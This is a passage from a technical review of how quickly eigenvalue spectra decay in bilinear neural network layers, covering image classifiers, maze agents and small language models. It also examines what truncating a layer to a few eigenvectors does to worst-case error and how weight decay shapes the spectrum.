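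This pair is also a counterexample to the claim by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues that symmetrising layer by layer is enough to match tensors with polynomials in a stack. Their method gives networks A and B a similarity of zero. They do recognise that full symmetrisation would require the whole tensor and destroy the tree structure. The eight input indices of a three-layer network have 40,320 orderings. Swapping the two branches below any of its seven layer copies gives an equivalent ordering, so the orderings fall into groups of 128, which leaves 315 different arrangements to average. With four layers there are about 639 million.

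Even given the symmetrised tensor, computing its spectral norm would be intractable in general, as it already is for a single layer with many outputs. The Frobenius bound is much weaker but takes polynomial time to compute.

### Layer-by-layer SVD and the global method on SVHN

Dooms and colleagues compared the two ways of ranking directions on a three-layer SVHN model of width 256. One applied an ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer separately, and the other was their global algorithm. They report each bond's effective dimension, which is a smooth count of the directions that matter.

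| Bond | SVD of each layer | Global method |
|---|---|---|
| Above the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Above layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Above layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Above layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers looks low-rank when analyzed separately. The global method finds far fewer important directions because it leaves out those that later layers don't use. For instance, if a layer has 256 equally strong outputs and the next layer uses only two of them, the layer's own SVD finds 256 important directions, while the global method finds two.

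The low counts are partly due to the appended constant. Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm in the first two layers, so these layers are close to linear. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every bond.

The size of the gap also depends on how the effective dimension was calculated, and the paper gives no formula. If the global figures come from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix and the SVD figures from singular values, squaring alone could produce much of the difference. A bond with one singular value of 1 and 255 of 0.04 has an effective rank of 89 when we use the singular values and 2.0 when we use their squares. Both values come from the same spectrum, and they are close to the two figures for the bond above the embedding.

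Truncating the model gives evidence that doesn't depend on this definition. The model keeps its accuracy until about 70% of the bond dimensions have been removed. That leaves an average of about 77 dimensions per bond, several times the effective dimensions that the global method gives.

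## How quickly do the spectra of trained image models decay?

In small image classifiers, keeping a handful of eigenvectors per class preserves nearly all the accuracy, but the published eigenvalues fall much more slowly than this suggests. Only one published digit spectrum has labelled values, and keeping six of its eigenvectors still leaves a worst-case error of more than half the largest possible output. Accuracy can stay high despite this error because it depends only on which class scores highest on the test images, while the worst-case error covers every input of a given length.

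### One bilinear layer on MNIST

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images instead of digits. Each model has a single bilinear layer, which they decompose along the ten class scores. The model whose spectra they plot has 512 eigenvalues for each class.

Many of the top eigenvectors look like parts of images when mapped back to pixels. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to features that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. For Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

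Pearce and colleagues describe all but a small fraction of the eigenvalues as negligible. For the digit 5, the labelled positive eigenvalues are 0.14, 0.11 and 0.10, and the labelled negative ones are −0.18, −0.16, −0.13 and −0.10. The worst-case error, as a share of the largest output, is the largest discarded eigenvalue magnitude divided by 0.18.

| Eigenvectors kept | Largest discarded magnitude | Ratio to the largest eigenvalue |
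|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

To bring the ratio down to 0.1, a truncation would have to keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.018 in magnitude. The ratios for images could be higher or lower because the embedding stretches some directions more than others.

### Accuracy after truncation

Pearce and colleagues also measured accuracy after keeping only the n eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue magnitudes for each digit. They tested six model widths between 30 and 1,000, with five training runs per width. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by only about 0.01%, or one image in the 10,000-image MNIST test set. The first few eigenvectors had a similar effect on accuracy at every width, although narrower models tended to have a lower rank.

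In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues made the more cautious claim that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy of a model of width 300 by less than 1%. The loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

The eigenvalues themselves may not shrink exponentially. A classifier's decision changes only when the error exceeds the margin between the two highest scores. Once the errors are smaller than most margins, accuracy stops improving, even if the discarded eigenvalues are still large. Many decisions can also change with little effect on accuracy. If truncation causes 21 new mistakes and corrects 20 old ones, the number of correct decisions falls by only one.

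MNIST is also an easy test. Dooms and colleagues point out that linear models can solve it, so a classifier may not need many quadratic terms to do well.

The negative eigenvectors matter for some images. In the workshop model, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line through the middle of the image, so Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel this response. In the later paper, they examine a badly drawn 5 that the model classifies correctly. The positive eigenvectors give the classes 5, 6 and 8 about the same support, and 5 wins because its negative eigenvectors reduce its score the least.

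### Consistency across training runs

Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors of the same rank from separate training runs to test whether the top ones depend mainly on the random starting weights. If they did, a short description of one model would reveal little about another. The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model width, and the similarity was generally higher in wider models.

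The workshop paper compared each eigenvector with its best match instead of with the eigenvector of the same rank. Between models of width 300, the best matches had a similarity of around 0.9 for about the first five positive eigenvectors of each digit. Even models of width 30 contained eigenvectors with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of the larger model. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.03, ignoring sign. Choosing the best match from many candidates raises the reported similarities somewhat.

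These similarities suggest that the task largely determines the leading eigenvectors. But they don't measure the discarded eigenvalues, and a similarity of 0.85 leaves 28% of an eigenvector's squared length in other directions. Eigenvectors can also easily change order when their eigenvalues are close, as 0.11 and 0.10 are for the digit 5.

Similar eigenvectors also appear in a layer that isn't quite bilinear. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, restore a nonlinear function to one side of the product:

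σ(z) = (z − 0.01·sign(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|).

This is close to z when z is small and levels off near 2 or −2 when z is large. In two-layer MNIST models, the new function reached 97.85% accuracy, compared with 97.80% for bilinear layers, and reduced the test loss from 0.143 to 0.083.

Abohwo and Mosen obtain eigenvectors by decomposing the layer's weights as if it were bilinear. Averaged over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear model, and no similarity was below 0.5. In their plots of the spectra for the digits 5 to 9, the first few eigenvalues stand out.

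They don't test truncation, and for their layer the discarded eigenvalues wouldn't bound the error anyway. If z = 2, for example, σ(z) is 0.995, so the bilinear formula overstates the neuron's contribution by a factor of about two. At z = 10, it overstates the contribution by a factor of six. This error remains even if we keep all the eigenvectors.

### Weight decay and input noise

The way a model is trained also affects how many eigenvalues matter. Pearce and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is the square of the summed eigenvalue magnitudes divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier six-eigenvalue example, the effective rank is 9.4²/34.54 ≈ 2.6, so the spectrum behaves roughly like two or three equal eigenvalues.

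In experiments on image models, weight decay lowered the effective rank. The penalty on large weights shrank the long tail of small eigenvalues, in some cases to zero, and hardly changed the eigenvectors. This makes a model easier to analyse in full, because fewer eigenvectors remain to inspect.

Their statements about input noise conflict. In the main text they write that adding more Gaussian noise to the training images gives a lower-rank spectrum, citing Appendix E. But in that appendix they measure the effective rank and conclude that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors. The appendix is the better evidence, since the main text offers no separate measurement. They may have confused having fewer important eigenvectors with having sparser ones, since noise concentrates each eigenvector on fewer pixels.

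There is also a plausible reason for noise to raise the effective rank. Let Q act directly on pixels, and add independent Gaussian noise n with standard deviation s to every pixel of an image x. The output changes by 2xᵀQn + nᵀQn, and the variance of this change is

4s²‖Qx‖² + 2s⁴ Σᵢ λᵢ².

The last term depends on the squares of the eigenvalues. Replacing one eigenvalue of 1 with four of 0.25 keeps the sum of magnitudes the same but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25. Spreading a computation over more eigenvectors can therefore make the outputs of a model trained with noise steadier. This fits the intuition of Pearce and colleagues that noise produces more numerous and more specialised eigenvectors.

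Accuracy changed little by comparison. It was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2% across five models with increasing noise, so models with nearly the same accuracy can have different spectra. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels also raised the rank, because the model learned separate eigenvectors for the same pattern at different positions.

A low effective rank does give a limited guarantee about the worst case. Call the effective rank ρ. Since Σλᵢ² is at most |λ₁| Σ|λᵢ|, the sum of the magnitudes is at most ρ|λ₁|. Since |λₖ₊₁| is at most that sum divided by k + 1,

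|λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁| ≤ ρ/(k + 1).

For example, if the effective rank is 5, keeping 49 eigenvectors guarantees a ratio of at most 0.1. Far fewer are enough if the eigenvalues decay quickly.

### A target image and its negative

In the digit experiments, nobody knows in advance how many eigenvectors the task should require. Pearce and colleagues took a task with a known rule from an interpretability challenge. An image counts as "true" if it is close enough to either a target image of a handwritten 1 or the target's negative, which replaces each pixel value t with 1 − t.

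One square is enough for this rule. Subtracting ½ from every pixel turns the target into some vector v and its negative into −v, and both have the same squared projection onto v. The layer's biases can supply the shift and the threshold for a "true" answer.

The trained model came close to this solution. Along the direction "true minus false", the labelled eigenvalues are 0.19, −0.04, 0.02 and −0.02. The top eigenvector resembles the target, and Pearce and colleagues judge it sufficient for the task. Keeping only this eigenvector gives a ratio of 0.04/0.19 ≈ 0.21, and keeping two gives about 0.11. The spectrum decays much faster than the digit 5's. The smaller eigenvectors seem to fit peculiarities of the training data, and they disappear with stronger regularisation.

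### Modular addition

For modular addition we can derive the whole spectrum. The task is to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by p. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden neurons on this task, with p = 113. The first 113 of the 226 input entries contain a single 1 at the position for a, and the other 113 encode b in the same way. The network first memorised the training pairs and later reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. Its weights kept changing after that and settled on particular Fourier frequencies near the end of training.

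A network that uses the frequency f can score each possible answer c by

cos(ω(a + b − c)), where ω = 2πf/p.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. To find the eigenvalues, define two vectors g and h with p entries each:

gⱼ = cos(ωj − ωc/2) and hⱼ = sin(ωj − ωc/2).

For a non-zero frequency and an odd prime p, these vectors are at right angles and each has squared length p/2. The rule for the cosine of a sum gives

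cos(ω(a + b − c)) = gₐg_b − hₐh_b.

Each product is a difference of two squares, so the score equals

¼(gₐ + g_b)² − ¼(gₐ − g_b)² − ¼(hₐ + h_b)² + ¼(hₐ − h_b)².

The four brackets are the input's projections onto (g, g), (g, −g), (h, h) and (h, −h). These vectors are orthogonal and have squared length p, so scaling them to length one turns each coefficient of ±¼ into an eigenvalue of ±p/4. One frequency therefore gives two eigenvalues of p/4 and two of −p/4, which are ±28.25 for p = 113.

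Different frequencies use perpendicular vectors, so F frequencies give 4F non-zero eigenvalues. If all the frequencies have the same strength, the effective rank is exactly 4F. The ratio |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁| stays at 1 until we have kept all 4F eigenvectors, then falls to zero. With five such frequencies, we need 20 eigenvectors for a description that is exact on every input, and keeping only 19 gives the same worst-case error as keeping none.

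Accuracy gives a very different picture. Suppose we keep only the two positive eigenvectors for each frequency. Since g² + h² = 1 at every position, their contribution is

¼(gₐ + g_b)² + ¼(hₐ − h_b)² = ½ + ½cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The constant is the same for every possible answer, and the cosine is still highest for the correct one, so 10 of the 20 eigenvectors are enough for 100% accuracy on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. But the worst-case error is as large as the largest possible output. On an input along (g, −g), the full layer gives a large negative score and the truncated layer gives zero. An accuracy test would never include this input because it doesn't represent any pair of numbers.

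The same identity limits what we can predict about a trained network, because the valid inputs don't determine the interaction matrix. A network could learn only the positive squares and still answer every question correctly, with two non-zero eigenvalues per frequency instead of four. The count of 4F holds if the network learns the products of a-entries and b-entries without extra terms that depend on a or b alone. Three products per frequency are enough to score all 113 answers, so the 64 hidden neurons can represent at least 21 frequencies, or 84 non-zero eigenvalues per answer.

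### Three layers on house numbers

The three-layer SVHN model of Dooms and colleagues is a harder test. It loses no accuracy when 70% of its bond dimensions are removed, and only a little when about 90% are removed, which leaves an average of about 26 dimensions per bond.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the MNIST results. A bond dimension is a direction that all ten outputs share, whereas the MNIST experiments kept a separate list of eigenvectors for each digit.

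Dooms and colleagues also measured the loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the chosen class. It changes little over much of the truncation, then dips at around 90% truncation before rising sharply. They are unsure why, but suggest that the removed dimensions contain spurious correlations, some of which offset each other until truncation removes them all. A change in the loss means the outputs have changed, even if the new predictions are better.

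Their third measurement, the Frobenius norm of the whole network's tensor as dimensions are removed, comes closest to measuring the discarded spectrum. They found that only a handful of dimensions contribute much to the norm. This supports a low-rank description more directly than accuracy does, but the resulting bound on individual outputs is still loose because it grows with the eighth power of the input's length.

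### Agents that solve mazes

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extended the eigendecomposition to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. The agents play simple video games, including one in which a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Their networks use convolutions, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image. A bilinear convolution multiplies the outputs of two convolutions, so each result is a quadratic form in the pixels or features of one patch.

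In the final fully connected layer, the spectrum for the agent's actions has one very large positive eigenvalue and many smaller ones that still matter. Keeping only the top eigenvector for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100% in the mazes. The success rate doesn't measure the error in the action scores, because an agent can take a few wrong turns, or choose its actions with different probabilities, and still reach the cheese.

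For the convolutional layers, Oozeer and colleagues kept the top k eigenvectors of each output channel and ran the agent in 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps. Two eigenvectors per channel restored full performance, even when they truncated all the convolutional layers together. This result was guaranteed, because each channel is the product of two linear maps, like a single hidden neuron, so its matrix has at most two non-zero eigenvalues and keeping both discards nothing.

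Keeping one eigenvector per channel is a real truncation. If q is the cosine similarity between the two filters that a channel multiplies, the eigenvalue formula for a single neuron gives

|λ₂|/|λ₁| = (1 − |q|)/(1 + |q|).

This ratio is 1 for perpendicular filters and ⅓ for filters with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Keeping only one eigenvector therefore leaves a large worst-case error unless the two filters are nearly identical or nearly opposite. With this truncation in every convolutional layer, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves and needed more steps.

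Directions that combine several channels have more non-zero eigenvalues. Oozeer and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to detect cheese at one position in the maze. They then decomposed the preceding layer along the probe's most important direction and found many non-zero eigenvalues instead of two. That direction accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 directions were needed to reach 90%.

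The maze results also show that task success can depend little on a particular layer. When Oozeer and colleagues removed the output of the last bilinear convolution, the agent still solved the mazes, although it took more steps on average. Skip connections carry information around this layer, so the agent can succeed even when a truncation keeps none of the layer's eigenvectors.

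## How quickly do the spectra of language models decay?

The published evidence doesn't settle how quickly the spectra of language models decay. There appears to be only one published eigenvalue spectrum from a bilinear language model. Two of its eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, but by a rough estimate the third is still about a quarter of the largest. The other evidence is mainly correlations measured on real text, which don't bound the error on other inputs.

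### Three bilinear transformers

Pearce and colleagues tested truncation on three transformers with bilinear layers. The smallest is the TinyStories model from earlier sections. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 6 | 512 | 2 billion |
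| FineWeb small | 162 million | 12 | 768 | 32 billion |
| FineWeb medium | 335 million | 16 | 1,024 | 32 billion |

(The two FineWeb widths are GPT-2's, which fit the parameter counts.) Each output direction has as many eigenvalues as the model's width.

An image classifier has one natural output direction per class, but a layer in the middle of a language model has no comparable set of directions, so Pearce and colleagues took theirs from SAEs trained on the layer's outputs. An SAE computes each feature's value by projecting the layer's output onto an encoder direction. With that direction as u, the feature's value is xᵀQx, and the eigendecomposition applies as before.

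Their SAEs keep only the 30 largest feature values on each input and set the others to zero, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' values as well as its own. If truncation can change each feature's value by up to ε, the same 30 features are certain to stay active only when the 30th and 31st largest values differ by more than 2ε.

### The sentiment-negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues show only one language spectrum, for a feature in layer 4 of the TinyStories model that they selected by hand as a clear example. This feature, which they call the not-good feature, is active on negation words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability that a positive word such as "good" or "safe" comes next. A partner feature points in almost the opposite direction and favours negative words such as "bad" and "sad".

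The not-good feature works much like a logical AND. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features that favour negative words, but each kind has almost no effect alone. When both are present, the layer turns a prediction of "bad" into a prediction of "good". One input feature for positive sentiment interacts with negation in the opposite way and lowers the output.

The spectrum has two outliers, +0.62 and −0.66. Write p and n for their eigenvectors. The part of the output that they account for is

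0.62(p·x)² − 0.66(n·x)²,

which factors into

(√0.62 p·x + √0.66 n·x)(√0.62 p·x − √0.66 n·x).

This is the output of a single hidden neuron. Its two weight vectors each have a squared length of 1.28, and their inner product is −0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular, at about 92 degrees. If a and b are these vectors scaled to unit length, the expression becomes 1.28(a·x)(b·x). The input x = a gives only −0.04 because the two squares almost cancel, which matches the weak effect of negation or sentiment alone.

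The feature needs both eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue by magnitude is −0.66, so truncating to one eigenvector leaves −0.66(n·x)², which is never positive. The truncated feature could never detect a negated sentiment, and its worst-case error would be 94% of the largest possible output.

With both eigenvectors kept, the truncated value has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation across all inputs, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Even with the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.76 leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, so the truncated value typically differs from the activation by about 0.65 standard deviations. The other 510 eigenvalues account for the rest of the computation.

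### How large is the rest of the spectrum?

Pearce and colleagues plot the spectrum beside that of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. They don't state the third-largest eigenvalue magnitude, which the error bound requires. But they report that the interactions between pairs of different input features have a standard deviation of 0.004, which is enough for a rough estimate.

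If the input features have length one and spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, the entries of Q have about the same standard deviation as the interactions. The squared Frobenius norm of Q is then

512² × 0.004² ≈ 4.2.

The two outliers contribute 0.62² + 0.66² ≈ 0.8 of this, or about a fifth. The discarded eigenvalues contribute the other four fifths, so their root mean square is 0.08. The largest of them is at least this large, whatever the shape of the bulk. If the bulk follows the semicircle law for random matrices, its largest eigenvalue is about 0.16.

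On this estimate, the ratio |λ₃|/|λ₁| is about 0.16/0.66 ≈ 0.25. If the layer's inputs come from RMSNorm, with the gains folded into Q, their squared length is 512, and the worst-case error is about 83, compared with a largest possible output of 338. To reduce the worst-case error to a tenth of the largest possible output, a truncation would have to keep about half of the 512 eigenvectors. The effective rank would be above 300, even though two eigenvalues clearly stand out.

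These figures could be well off, because the standard deviation is rounded, the input features may not spread evenly, and training may have given the bulk a different shape. Still, the estimate shows how a spectrum with a striking pair of outliers can also have a large worst-case error. The bulk of small eigenvalues can matter a great deal for an error guarantee even when it matters little for interpreting the circuit.

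### Correlations across many features

One hand-picked circuit could be unusual, so Pearce and colleagues also tested many features in a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. They measured the correlation between each feature's true activation and its truncated value, using only inputs on which the feature was active. With a single eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily as they added more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Low correlations occurred mainly for features with weak activations.

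This is good evidence that a few eigenvectors capture much of what makes these features strongly active on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence that the eigenvalues decay. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, so the discarded eigenvectors can contribute nearly as much variation as the kept ones, even on the inputs that suit the truncation best.

They left out inactive features because correlations for those features are generally lower, which they attribute to "noise". But a bilinear layer is deterministic, so the small values on those inputs are part of its output, and any error in them counts towards the worst case.

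### The same layer with different SAEs

The apparent rank of a feature also depends on how long its SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 in the medium FineWeb model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs had 16 features per model dimension, compared with four in the sentiment example. The table shows the correlations when each feature is truncated to two eigenvectors.

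| Training steps (relative) | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error barely changed. The loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output, improved only slightly. But the mean correlation more than tripled. In the SAEs with the least training, the features fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. With more training, the distribution shifted towards high correlations and the split disappeared. A feature's correlation was only weakly related to how often it was active.

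The language model's weights were the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues suspect a hidden transition as the SAE converges. One plausible mechanism is that the SAE starts with mixed directions and gradually separates them. The interaction matrix Q depends linearly on the output direction u, so if u is an equal mix of ten directions that each need two eigenvectors, Q is the same mix of their matrices and can need twenty. Separating the directions would then lower the apparent rank without changing the layer.

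Weyl's inequality makes this more precise. Let u* be a direction of length one whose interaction matrix has rank two, and let u be another direction of length one at an angle θ to it. Then u = cos θ u* + sin θ w for some perpendicular w of length one, and the third-largest eigenvalue magnitude for u is at most

sin θ · ‖Q(w)‖,

where ‖Q(w)‖ is the operator norm of the interaction matrix for w. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.17, and at 60 degrees it is 0.87. An SAE whose directions are still far from the right ones can therefore make a simple computation look complicated.

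The correlation could also improve without the discarded part of the spectrum shrinking. Each SAE has its own features, which are active on different inputs. Suppose that the truncation error has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the truncated value. Raising the standard deviation of the truncated values from 0.17 to 0.73 then raises their correlation with the true activation from 0.17 to 0.59. The whole improvement in the table could therefore come from features whose strength varies more, with no reduction in error. The eigenvalues for the five sets of features would distinguish between the two explanations, but Pearce and colleagues report only the correlations.

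On either explanation, the layer has no single rank. The rank depends on the output direction, so a low rank for SAE features doesn't imply a low rank for the directions between them. Even exact formulas for all the SAE's features would leave part of the layer's output undescribed, because the SAE's normalised reconstruction error was still 0.15 after the longest training.

Output directions can also come from the model's vocabulary. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer TinyStories model of width 1,024 and decomposed its bilinear layer along the direction that raises the score of the word "swim". Some of the leading eigenvectors detected grammar that would suit any verb, such as the phrase "love to". Here too, a modest change in the output direction changed the leading eigenvectors. They became more specific after the average direction for nine other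 verbs was subtracted. One responded to aquatic animals, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to puddles, baths and other water that people don't usually swim in.

They describe these results as preliminary and don't test truncation on this model. The model also has no normalisation layers, so its architecture doesn't fix the length r that a bound would need.

### Why a high correlation doesn't limit the error

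Correlation is unaffected by changes in scale or offset, and truncation can easily introduce an offset. Suppose a layer's input vectors have 512 dimensions and squared length 512, and truncation discards 510 eigenvalues of 0.05. The discarded terms add up to 0.05 times the input's squared length outside the two kept directions. If those two directions hold little of the input, this sum is always close to 25.6. The truncated value then follows the true one almost perfectly but is about 25 too low, which could be enough to remove the feature from the 30 largest.

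Restricting the test to active inputs hides false activations. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂, the positive square alone is exact whenever the two inputs are equal, so the correlation on such inputs is perfect. A test that counts only inputs with a positive product excludes (2, 0), where the truncation responds to a single feature even though the product is zero.

The restriction excludes almost all inputs for an average feature. The TinyStories SAEs have 2,048 features and allow at most 30 to be active at once, so an average feature is active on at most 1.5% of inputs. The SAEs in the training-time experiment have 16,384 features if the model's width is 1,024, which puts the share below 0.2%.

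The choice of features also depends on data. For a fixed output direction, the eigenvalue bound holds for every input of the stated length, however the direction was found. But an SAE learns its directions from a sample of text, about 150 million tokens in Pearce and colleagues' standard set-up. A computation that never runs on that text may have no feature of its own, so nobody would examine its spectrum. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on data as a limitation of the method.

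*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains linear maps that translate an ordinary language model's intermediate activations into its final prediction. In GPT-2 small, the best rank-64 approximation to what these maps learned, beyond copying their input, kept only 59% of the squared Frobenius norm. Truncating a trained map to rank 64 raised its prediction error at the final layer by 54%, but a map trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full map's error. The low-rank map had learned a very different matrix that gives similar predictions on activations that occur in practice.

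The same could happen with a bilinear layer. Fitting a few squares to its outputs on real text would probably give higher correlations than truncation does, because the fit could use the structure of the text. But the error bound would then have to come from the eigenvalues of the difference between Q and the fitted matrix, not from the discarded eigenvalues.

### Spectra of attention heads

Spectra of bilinear layers in language models are scarce, but attention heads may offer related evidence. An attention head scores how strongly one position in a text should draw on another, and before the softmax this score is a bilinear form xᵀMy, where x and y are the vectors at the two positions. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) computes the singular values of M for every head in five models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen. It finds that the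 spectrum is flat in every case and that compressible structure appears only when the calculation includes real text.

This is a reason for caution in inferring eigenvalue decay from behaviour on text, but it doesn't predict the spectrum of a bilinear layer. The architecture limits M to a rank of 64 or 128 in these models, so each head has to work within that rank, and training may well use all of it. A bilinear layer has no such bottleneck.

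Attention heads have the same balance of signs as hidden neurons. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) proves that for almost all choices of a head's weights, the symmetric part of M has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, with the rest zero. Each term in the symmetric part contributes one positive and one negative square, as a hidden neuron does. The theorem determines only the number of eigenvalues of each sign, so it is compatible with both fast and slow decay.

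### The missing eigenvalue

No one appears to have published the largest discarded eigenvalue of a trained bilinear language model, scaled to the length of the layer's inputs. Pearce and colleagues report neither the eigenvalue nor the input length for their three models. Abohwo and Mosen also trained a small bilinear transformer on TinyStories, with four layers of width 128, but report only its perplexity and its final loss, which was 1.907 compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU. They plot spectra only for digit classifiers.

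Work from 2026 on tensor transformers, which replace both the MLP and the attention with polynomial versions, hasn't filled the gap. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has two attention layers, 2.9 million parameters and no bilinear MLP layers. They compared 101 checkpoints from its training and found sharp transitions that other similarity measures blurred. Their measure averages over random Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't give a worst case either. To keep the model polynomial, they replaced the usual normalisation with a single scaling factor computed from the first token's vector. The vectors at later positions therefore have no fixed length, and a bound would need a separate limit on r.

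Logan Riggs Smith, one of the paper's two senior authors, has trained and released larger tensor transformers, with about 500 million parameters. The published comparison covers how quickly their loss falls but doesn't include their eigenvalues. He also says that he can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. He finds even small language tasks hard to reverse-engineer in these models, so exact access to the interaction matrices evidently doesn't make a model easy to understand.

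Tarasov and colleagues say that a bilinear version of a deployed language model has to be trained from scratch, because deployed models mostly use gated layers with an activation function. That overstates the difficulty, since Pearce and colleagues had already converted TinyLlama by further training, although they didn't publish its spectra.

An ordinary computer can do the missing calculation for the TinyStories model in minutes. It requires folding the normalisation gains into the weights and decomposing one 512 × 512 matrix for each of 2,048 features. Each feature's third-largest eigenvalue magnitude, multiplied by 512, would give the exact worst-case error of its two-eigenvector description on RMSNorm inputs.

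## Why would training make the eigenvalues decay?

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that most training runs include, favours interaction matrices with few large eigenvalues. How much the eigenvalues decay also depends on the task and on the amount of data and how noisy it is. Storing many facts in a layer favours a flat spectrum, however strong the penalty.

### Weight decay as a penalty on eigenvalues

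We start with a simpler network than a bilinear layer. Each hidden neuron squares one projection of the input, wₕ·x, and a fixed output weight aₕ of +1 or −1 multiplies the result. The output is Σₕ aₕ(wₕ·x)², so Q = Σₕ aₕwₕwₕᵀ. Weight decay with strength β adds β Σₕ ‖wₕ‖² to the training loss.

Many sets of weights give the same Q, and the penalty favours the cheapest of them. Each term aₕwₕwₕᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, of magnitude ‖wₕ‖², which is therefore also its nuclear norm. By the triangle inequality, the nuclear norm of Q is at most Σₕ ‖wₕ‖². The two are equal if the network uses one neuron per eigenvector, with weights √|λᵢ| vᵢ and an output weight that has the sign of λᵢ. The lowest possible penalty for a given Q is therefore

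β Σᵢ |λᵢ|.

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, prove this for networks with at least d neurons of each sign.

The same holds for bilinear neurons with fixed output weights. The two eigenvalue magnitudes of a neuron add up to ‖l‖‖r‖, which is at most ½(‖l‖² + ‖r‖²), so the lowest penalty is 2β Σᵢ |λᵢ|. In the matrix version of this inequality, the nuclear norm of ABᵀ is at most half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of A and B. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) uses this version for attention.

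To see why this penalty removes small eigenvalues, suppose that the loss without weight decay is ½‖Q − M‖_F² for some target matrix M. (With standard Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and a free constant term, the mean squared error has this form up to a factor.) The best Q then has the same eigenvectors as M. Eigenvalues of M with magnitude at most β become zero, and the rest move towards zero by β, an operation called soft thresholding. A penalty on λ² would not remove small eigenvalues, because its slope vanishes at zero. It would shrink every eigenvalue by the same percentage, leaving the ratios between them unchanged.

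If the target has the six eigenvalues from earlier and β = 0.45, soft thresholding turns 5, −3, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 into 4.55, −2.55, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Keeping two eigenvectors then leaves a worst-case error of 1% of the largest output instead of 10%.

Weight decay also removes weights that are never used on the training data. The gradient of the loss with respect to l or r on one example is a multiple of the input x. If a pixel is black in every training image, plain gradient descent never changes the weights attached to it, and their random starting values remain in Q. These weights have no effect on the outputs for the training or test images, but they count fully towards the worst-case error. With weight decay, they shrink exponentially during training.

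### When the output weights are trained too

In a real bilinear layer, training also adjusts the output weights, and weight decay usually applies to them too, which changes the penalty. Bartan and Pilanci (2021) derive this penalty for squared units with one output in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*. If the projection has length one and α is the output weight after rescaling, the penalty on each neuron is proportional to |α|^(2/3) instead of |α|. They also show that finding the best network under this penalty is NP-hard. Penalizing the cubes of the weights would restore the nuclear norm and make the problem solvable in polynomial time.

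They don't treat neurons with different l and r, but the argument extends to them. Define a neuron's size as s = |c|‖l‖‖r‖. Three positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so

c² + ‖l‖² + ‖r‖² ≥ 3s^(2/3).

Rescaling the three sets of weights against each other reaches this minimum without changing the neuron's output. The penalty for the whole layer becomes 3β Σₕ sₕ^(2/3).

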